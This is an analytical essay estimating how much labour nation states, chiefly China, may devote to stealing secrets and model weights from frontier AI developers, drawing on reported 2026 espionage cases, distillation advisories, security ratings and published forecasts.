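Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device in one of its San Francisco offices, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). SecurityWeek's *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, with secretly installing it. OpenAI dismissed the engineer. *Espionage Comes For AI* (Bhutia, 2026) describes the case as possibly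 the first confirmed spying inside an AI company. However, a charge does not prove guilt, and the engineer's nationality does not show that a government was involved.

Before its shares began trading in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure its employees. The quoted passage does not give the number of applicants or identify who sent them. SentinelOne also received applications from North Koreans using false identities, and some such applicants may want only the salary.

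| Date | Target | People approached | Known outcome | Rough labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI employees | Fewer than 10 | OpenAI blocked the emails to work accounts | 0.02 to 0.17 operator-years |
| February and July 2026 | AI policy experts | Fewer than 10 | At least one saw through the emails | 0.1 to 1 operator-year |
| September 2026 | An OpenAI meeting room | Not applicable | Device found, engineer charged | Unknown, and no state established |
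| Before November 2026 | Anthropic's recruiters | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The figures for 2026 assume between one operator working for a month and two working for six months. On these estimates, the only known state-linked hacking campaign against a frontier developer's staff took at most about a fiftieth of the lowest estimate for Sophos (8 person-years). Four groups targeted Mitsubishi Electric in about a decade. Nobody has publicly shown that SweetSpecter or TA419 returned to the same AI developer after a failure. In the older cases, such a return is the best sign of sustained interest.

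The record is longer if it includes Google and Microsoft, which also develop AI models. Chinese hackers broke into Google in 2009 and into the email accounts of Microsoft customers in 2023. But the first attack came long before today's models, and the second targeted government email.

### Distillation

Chinese companies can also get some of an American model's abilities by asking it a very large number of questions and training their own model on the answers. They don't need the weights or access to the developer's network for this.

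Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes an April 2026 White House memo in which the US government made the accusation publicly. The most detailed version is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint September advisory from the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024.

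American developers restrict access from China, so the companies went through cloud providers, shared subscriptions and resellers known as "transfer stations". If a developer blocked one path, software switched to another. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. They recognise distillation as a legitimate technique but object to the scale, the evasion and the breach of the developers' terms of use.

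The developers have made similar accusations. Anthropic counted seven Chinese labs rather than six, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). OpenAI linked part of a campaign against its reasoning models to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence.

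Some details in the advisory don't fit together. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, and DeepSeek had released R1 at the start of the year. DeepSeek later updated R1 and V3, which may explain part of the mismatch, but GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 can't have helped train the original R1. The list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published. These problems are a reason not to rely on the advisory for exact dates, but they don't refute its main accusation.

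The role of the Chinese state is also in dispute. The agencies write that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", but the summary and attribution sections give no evidence for this. It is also a much weaker claim than saying the government ordered or paid for the campaigns. Press accounts can make it sound stronger. Axios refers to "China-backed actors" in its first sentence, but later describes the memo as accusing "mostly China-based actors".

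Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, two months before the advisory, according to a November 2026 Reuters report, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*. In the same report, an unnamed American official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The three agencies go further than either and call it the core of the companies' strategy.

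Distillation doesn't belong in the formula for state hacking effort unless a government service directs it. As labour aimed at AI developers, though, it probably exceeds all the known hacking. If each of the six companies had five people working on it for a year and a half, they would have put in:

6 × 5 × 1.5 = 45 person-years

That is about 11 person-years for each of the four American developers whose models they used, assuming an equal split. The number of people is a guess, since the agencies don't give one.

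Ten billion tokens of model output would cost $150,000 at an assumed price of $15 per million, a small fraction of the $10 million budget that RAND allows for an OC4 operation. A government that can get part of what it wants through distillation has less reason to pay for a break-in. But a company can distil only models it can query, so the method does not work on models that developers keep for internal use. It also doesn't yield the weights, and it reveals little about how the developer trained the model. An intelligence service that wants any of these still has to hack the developer or recruit an insider.

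### How well the developers are defended

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had rated both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level RAND designed to stop criminal groups and insiders but not state operations. Two people familiar with the matter disclosed the ratings, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its questions.

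Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the US National Security Council and has researched how the two firms protect themselves, said they had not fully reached SL3. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do much more and that the government should require it.

Anthropic objected that RAND did the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. The objection is reasonable because a company keeps many of its defences secret, so an outside reviewer may rate its security too low. The reviewer may also miss weaknesses that only insiders know about and rate it too high.

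Anthropic's own statements support the general conclusion. According to Faisal, the company wrote in an August 2026 risk report that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It said sophisticated insiders and state attackers who combine new zero-days were "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no frontier developer could stop such attackers and that it was investing heavily in being able to. A company preparing to sell shares had little reason to exaggerate this weakness, although saying that its competitors shared it made the admission less damaging.

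Constantin reports that OpenAI told the Financial Times it treats the protection of its technology, data and people "as a matter of national importance". It has hired from the CIA, made a former FBI official its head of corporate security, and appointed a former NSA director to its board. Turnstiles and "tented spaces" divide up its offices. Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its employees, and it told the newspaper that it vets personnel strictly and controls their access. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit the building where its most advanced AI team works. Many of these measures are aimed at spies inside the company, whom RAND's experts considered the greatest threat to research ideas. They would do less against hackers who exploit a firewall flaw.

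*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports Rosen's view that better protection could also slow down model development, because the companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can see.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making models behave as intended). He said that no incident had prompted the decision. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) reports that training will start in January 2027 at the earliest, and that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research.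 Six weeks is short compared with the time RAND thinks SL5 would take, and because the delay is also meant for alignment work, it doesn't show how much new protection Anthropic will add.

The ratings affect estimates of effort because an attacker needs only enough labour to get past the defences. At a company below SL4, a state could succeed with an operation much smaller than the largest ones RAND describes. A record of small efforts would be reassuring only if the defences were strong enough to defeat them.

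### Why so few cases are public

Chinese services may have put little effort into hacking AI developers. The campaign against OpenAI fits this explanation, since a team with a high-priority order would probably have used better tools than an old program and ten emails. Distillation may also have removed much of the need to hack them. But artificial intelligence was already a priority in the Five-Year Plan in force in 2023, and Chinese hackers have spent years targeting companies with less valuable technology, such as NXP and Ericsson. It would be odd for the same services to give up after one attempt to reach OpenAI's staff.

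States also have more reason to hack AI developers than they used to. Faisal reports that on 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that leading AI companies had made undisclosed discoveries that threaten widely used encryption. An intelligence service would want these discoveries even if it had no interest in building AI models. So even if states put little effort into hacking AI developers up to 2026, that effort may grow.

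Another possibility is that hackers have got in without anyone noticing. Both known campaigns were email attacks reported by Proofpoint, whose business is email, and nobody has an equally good view of attacks that start from a firewall or a supplier. In the BRICKSTORM intrusions, which relied on equipment like firewalls, the hackers stayed hidden for 393 days on average. An intrusion that began after early November 2025 and stayed hidden that long would still be undiscovered in the first days of December 2026. The developers' low security ratings also make it more plausible that a careful group could go unseen.

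Companies may also know of incidents that they have not disclosed. OpenAI published its account of SweetSpecter about five months after the emails, and Sophos waited almost six years to describe the breach at Cyberoam in detail. Anthropic disclosed that it had received applicants with false identities in a document it needed for its share sale, but described no specific cases. This fits what many of RAND's experts said about well-resourced state attacks in general. Amodei's statement that no incident prompted the training delay is slight evidence against a recent serious breach at Anthropic, but it covers only what the company has detected.

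State hacking aimed at AI developers may become easier to judge, at least for Anthropic. F5 revealed its breach in a securities filing about two months after detecting it. Anthropic now has to report serious incidents to its shareholders too, though it can't report breaches it hasn't found.

A number of state break-ins could be missing from the public record because they were never detected or never disclosed. Suppose that developers detect half of all state break-ins and that one in five of those becomes public within a few years. Outsiders would then hear of one break-in in ten. If there had been five break-ins, the chance that none was public would be about 59 per cent. With twenty it would be 12 per cent, and with forty between 1 and 2 per cent. Both rates are guesses, but unless the true ones are much lower, the lack of public cases is compatible with several successful break-ins at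 AI developers and hard to reconcile with dozens.

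## How much effort a few AI developers could draw

Public cases reveal little about how much labour states spend on AI developers. Another method starts from the labour a state has and guesses how the state divides it:

**Effort per developer = the state's yearly capacity × the share given to AI developers ÷ the number of developers**

The result is in person-years per year, with support staff included.

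### A worked example

At the rate in RAND's definitions, a top state can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, or at least 10,000 person-years if each is full size. Suppose a state gives a tenth of this labour to hacking AI developers and divides it equally among five of them:

10,000 × 0.1 ÷ 5 = 200 person-years for each developer, every year

That is enough for two full-size OC4 operations a year against each company. This is only an illustration, because nobody outside the intelligence services knows the real share.

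An effort of 200 person-years a year would be far larger than any known case. The highest estimate for Sophos was 106 person-years, almost all over three years, or about 35 a year. If one in eight of the people were operators, as in GCHQ's team against Belgacom, each developer would face 25 full-time operators. If there were one support worker per operator, each developer would face 100 operators. Each team in the invented example equals 2.4 full-time operators, so this range is equivalent to about 10 to 42 such teams.

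The result changes greatly with the share and the number of targets. These figures are person-years per developer per year, for a state with a capacity of 10,000:

| Share given to AI developers | Two developers | Five developers | Ten developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| 5 per cent | 250 | 100 | 50 |
| 10 per cent | 500 | 200 | 100 |
| 30 per cent | 1,500 | 600 | 300 |

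The number of developers is the input with the best evidence. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory on distillation names models from four American companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI), and Meta would be a fifth. But a state may want only the one or two most capable models, and then the companies that make them would draw most of the effort.

The capacity figure comes from expert judgement. If RAND's 100 operations are a total that five states share equally, the worked example gives 40 person-years per developer instead of 200. The higher figure is possible for China, since the 10,000 people it requires would be less than 6 per cent of the 175,000 hackers implied by an FBI director's statement. But 10,000 people is also about five times the staff of the NSA's main hacking unit. The total may be too high because many OC4 operations may need fewer than 100 people, or too low because it leaves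 out OC5 operations.

The share is a guess. One way to make it less arbitrary is to suppose that half of a state's hacking goes to foreign governments, armed forces and dissidents, and that the other half is split equally among ten industries, including AI. If American developers draw half of the AI portion, and universities, chip makers and other countries' developers draw the rest, their share is 2.5 per cent:

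0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.025

Each of the five developers would then draw 50 person-years a year. These fractions are invented too, but they suggest that a state would give AI developers a tenth of its hacking labour only if it ranked them well above its other industrial targets.

The known attacks don't help much in choosing a share. The 2024 phishing campaign against OpenAI's employees took at most 0.17 operator-years. If each of the five developers drew only that much in a year, the share would be less than 0.01 per cent, far below the lowest row of the table. So either states have put almost no effort into hacking these companies, or nearly all of their work is hidden.

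The estimate also covers only one state. War on the Rocks (2025) points out that Russia's capable intelligence services could steal AI secrets too. A developer has to defend itself against the combined effort of all these states, although they would duplicate much of each other's work.

### What repeated attempts do

A state can afford operations that will probably fail if it can keep trying. RAND notes that its scores for how feasible an attack is apply to a single operation, and that many attempts have a higher chance of producing at least one success. Suppose each OC4 operation against a developer has a 10 per cent chance of stealing the weights. Two operations a year make ten in five years, and if they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

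1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65 per cent

In a single year, the two operations would have a 19 per cent chance of at least one success. These figures may understate the risk to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose current defences fall short of SL4. If each attempt had a 30 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 51 per cent with two attempts and 97 per cent with ten.

But attempts against one company are not independent, because a company that detects an operation learns what to fix. If each failure halved the next attempt's chance of success, ten attempts would have only a 19 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and the first attempt would account for more than half of that chance.

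A failed attempt can also help the hackers if it gets them something useful, like the passwords stolen at Hewlett Packard. If the chance of success started at 10 per cent and rose by two percentage points with each attempt, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts would be 88 per cent.

Uncertainty about the defences also matters. An outsider might give each attempt a 10 per cent chance of success because they think the company's defences are equally likely to always hold or to fail one time in five. Ten attempts then have only a 45 per cent chance of at least one success, because all ten fail if the defences always hold.

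Attempts against different developers are closer to independent than repeated attempts against the same one. In the worked example, a state makes ten attempts across the five companies in one year, and one success may be enough if their models are similar. However, the companies use some of the same software, so one flaw could let hackers into several of them, and a public warning about one operation alerts all of them.

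Hackers who expect to lose their access if they are detected might not make repeated attempts. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional future in which Chinese agencies step up their plans to steal an American company's model weights in mid-2026. The agencies believe they can do it with help from their spies, "but perhaps only once", so they have to choose between stealing the current model and waiting for a better one, at the risk that the company improves its security first.

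A service in that position would work on recruiting insiders and on gaining and keeping access. It could devote the equivalent of 200 full-time staff to one developer for several years without trying to copy the weights. A lack of visible attempts to copy them would then be poor evidence that the service was making little effort.

### Reasons to expect heavy concentration

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, to be possible by 2027. In one of the essays, *Lock Down the Labs*, he predicted that AI would become the top priority of every intelligence agency. He expected China to put billions of dollars and thousands of employees into infiltrating American developers once it understood the importance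 of AGI.

If Aschenbrenner's "thousands" means 3,000 people, that is 30 per cent of the assumed capacity, or 600 person-years a year for each of five developers. His figure for money implies even more. At the $100,000 per person-year in RAND's OC4 budget, $2 billion a year would pay for 20,000 person-years, twice the capacity in the worked example. China would have to expand its services or spend most of the money on things other than staff. Aschenbrenner does not explain how he arrived at either figure.

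His argument depends on how valuable the models are. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, RAND's Sella Nevo cited estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Someone who steals the weights avoids those costs, along with much of the spending on staff and infrastructure, and can then run the model cheaply.

Stealing a model may cost a state more than training one. If an OC4 operation costs $10 million and has a 10 per cent chance of success, a state spends $100 million on average for each success, which is more than GPT-4's estimated training cost. But training costs have risen since GPT-4, and a state that lacks the chips or the know-how may be unable to train a comparable model however much it spends.

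Having few targets also tends to concentrate hacking effort. Hackers who want chip designs can find them at many companies, as Chimera did, but only a handful of companies can train the most capable AI models. Even a modest share of a state's hacking labour therefore means a lot of effort against each of these companies.

Chinese bureaus that each want credit for obtaining valuable secrets could also hire contractors separately. If 30 bureaus each paid a team of five to spend a fifth of its time on the same developer, the teams would together put in 30 operator-years of work each year. No public evidence shows bureaus competing in this way over AI developers.

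The leadership of the MSS is also paying attention to Anthropic and OpenAI. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports on an article by the ministry's head, Chen Yixin, that named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking capabilities. Chen was writing about threats to China and did not accuse anyone of using the models against it. His article doesn't show that he has ordered anyone to hack either company.

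Constantin reports that the head of Strider, which sells intelligence about state espionage, told the Financial Times that states target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries. If so, the developers' share could be well above 2.5 per cent. But Strider sells to organisations worried about spies, so its head has a commercial reason to stress the threat.

### Reasons to expect less

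Distillation is a cheaper alternative to theft. The NSA, CISA and FBI say it has significantly shortened Chinese companies' development times and reduced their costs. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that the real danger is the theft of unreleased models, and distillation does not reduce the incentive to steal them.

Strong Chinese models weaken one motive for stealing American ones. *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) reports on Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI whose weights anyone can download. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* says most assessments suggest that China already matches the hacking capabilities of the leading American models or will in slightly less than a year.

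Chinese hackers already use open models. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) cites a finding by the Taiwanese security company TeamT5 that state-linked groups more than doubled the volume of their attacks after giving some of their work to DeepSeek and other open models. A service that wants AI for hacking therefore has less need to steal a model.

A short American lead also makes a stolen model less valuable. The Cipher Brief cites expert estimates that Chinese AI is 7 to 10 months behind American AI. If that is right, a stolen model saves China less than a year of work, and hackers must steal another when the developer trains a better one. Nevo said in 2024 that theft could provide years of advantage, which could still be true of an unreleased model far ahead of anything in China, or of one that speeds up AI research.

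China also needs enough chips to use what it steals. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that a stolen training method is valuable only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. They consider some methods more valuable than any single model, because a company can use them in every later generation of models. But if China's developers are already short of chips, a second or third stolen method may add little. Assigning more hackers to a single company can also bring diminishing returns, because they need to copy each version of the weights only once.

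Insiders could replace some of the hackers. In AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, Romeo Dean guessed that about 2,000 employees of the leading American developer would have access to important secrets in December 2026, and that 20 of them would be leaking to China. He assumed that the share of leakers would double by 2026 from 0.5 per cent, which he describes as roughly consistent with the share of spies among the Manhattan Project's most important staff.

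A poll in the same forecast implies a lower rate. Participants at a security workshop gave, on average, a 51 per cent chance that 200 top researchers on an American government project would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even if the project selected people to avoid this. That is about 0.36 per cent per researcher, or seven people in 2,000. The poll had only ten participants, and neither figure comes from evidence about current employees.

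Recruiting and managing insiders also takes labour. If each of Dean's 20 sources needed one officer and one analyst full time, they would take 40 person-years of work each year. Much of a state's effort against AI developers could therefore be work that doesn't appear in network logs.

States also have a limited number of excellent operators. RAND writes that even the most advanced states rarely carry out the largest operations. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that during the SolarWinds attack, which hit more than 200 organisations, operators controlled every intrusion by hand. The operators who could get into a well-defended AI developer are also the ones a state wants to use against foreign ministries, weapons makers and rival intelligence services.

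AI tools may ease this shortage. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) describes ARTEX as able to automate attacks on several organisations in quick succession. As such tools improve, operator-years become a weaker guide to what a state can achieve against an AI developer.

A state that steals from an AI company also risks being caught. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the company detects the theft, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team, and the United States attacks China's leading AI developer in return. A state that expected this response would be cautious. But public accusations and criminal charges haven't stopped Chinese hacking, so losing access probably deters the hackers more than embarrassment does.

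Few writers argue outright that states won't try to steal advanced AI. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, comes closest by questioning Aschenbrenner's claim that AGI could arrive by 2027. If AGI were much further away, intelligence agencies would have less reason to make AI developers their top target so soon. That objection looks weaker now that American models are capable enough for the head of the MSS to name them as a threat to China.

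### Better defences and the number of attempts

Some people who expect the largest efforts also say that theft is easy. Aschenbrenner wrote that a spy could learn important research secrets by going to parties in San Francisco or looking through office windows. He also quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was downloading all American AI research every night. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says that China and other powers have probably penetrated the leading developers. If theft is that easy, China does not need thousands of people to steal the research.

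Both claims can be true if they apply to different secrets or different times. Research ideas are much easier to steal than weights. Aschenbrenner also thought in 2024 that China was not yet making its most extreme efforts, and expected it to do so later, when the models were more valuable and better protected.

Better defences could therefore lead a state to put more effort into each operation and attempt fewer of them. In the worked example, the state has 1,000 people available to attack AI developers. It can use them to run ten OC4 operations a year against companies at SL3. If all five companies reached SL4, most of those operations should fail. The state could then put all 1,000 people into a single OC5 operation for several years, but that would leave nobody to attack the other four companies.

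*Implications of the AI security gap* argues that a company's security level matters even if it can't stop the largest operations. The example supports this. Reaching SL4 would not protect the one company the state chose, but it would greatly reduce the number of serious threats to the group. It would also force the state to decide which company it wanted most.

### The forecasts so far

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that American developers would leak "key AGI breakthroughs" to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. No public case shows that hackers or spies took such a breakthrough. The great improvement in Chinese models since the forecast isn't good evidence of a leak, because distillation and China's own research could also explain it.

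In April 2025, Dean forecast that the leading American developer would protect its weights at level 3 by December 2026, with a score of 3.3 when he allowed for levels in between. Judging by the ratings that Faisal reports, Dean was close but slightly too optimistic.

At an AI security workshop in Berkeley in November 2024, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal model weights from an American company before 2030. Four were neutral and two disagreed. People who attend such a workshop are probably more worried about theft than other experts. The respondents were asked only whether a theft would succeed, not how many people a state would use.

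| Forecast | When made | Situation in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months (Situational Awareness) | June 2024 | The period has ended without a confirmed public case |
| A state steals an American company's weights before 2030 (21 of 27 respondents) | November 2024 | Still open |
| Leading developer reaches level 3 by December 2026 (AI 2027) | April 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below it |
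| About 20 employees of the leading developer are leaking to China in December 2026 (AI 2027) | April 2025 | No public evidence either way |
| China steals the leading developer's weights in February 2027 (*AI 2027*) | April 2025 | Not yet due |

If a forecast date passes with no known theft, one may still have happened. Participants in another workshop poll gave only a 47 per cent chance that the US government would discover a theft in 2027 within a month, and the public might find out much later. The forecasts also don't measure effort, since a state could spend thousands of person-years and fail, or succeed with the help of one employee.

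### Effort against suppliers and staff

Much of the labour aimed at an AI developer may go into attacking its suppliers rather than its own network. Developers rent computing power from cloud companies, so some of their model weights are on other firms' servers. *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that China could tamper with parts for data centres. It adds that most AI chips are made and packaged in Taiwan, and that moving these supply chains to the United States would take years.

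Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that AI systems use particularly insecure software. Developers rely on programs with a huge number of outside components, and nobody usually audits the built-in software on AI chips. A flaw in a widely used component could let hackers into several developers' systems at once, so looking for such flaws may be a better use of hackers' time than attacking each developer separately.

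Hackers can also target employees through their personal accounts, as they tried to do with OpenAI's staff in 2024. A company may never find out about such attacks.

The 200 person-years per developer in the worked example might be divided like this:

- 100 on the developer's own network
- 50 on its employees, including their personal accounts and devices
- 50 on a cloud company that all five developers use

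The cloud company would then face 250 person-years of effort a year, two and a half times what any developer would face in its own network. A developer that counted only attacks on its own network would miss half the effort directed at it. The split is invented, but any supplier that serves several developers could draw more labour than any one of them.
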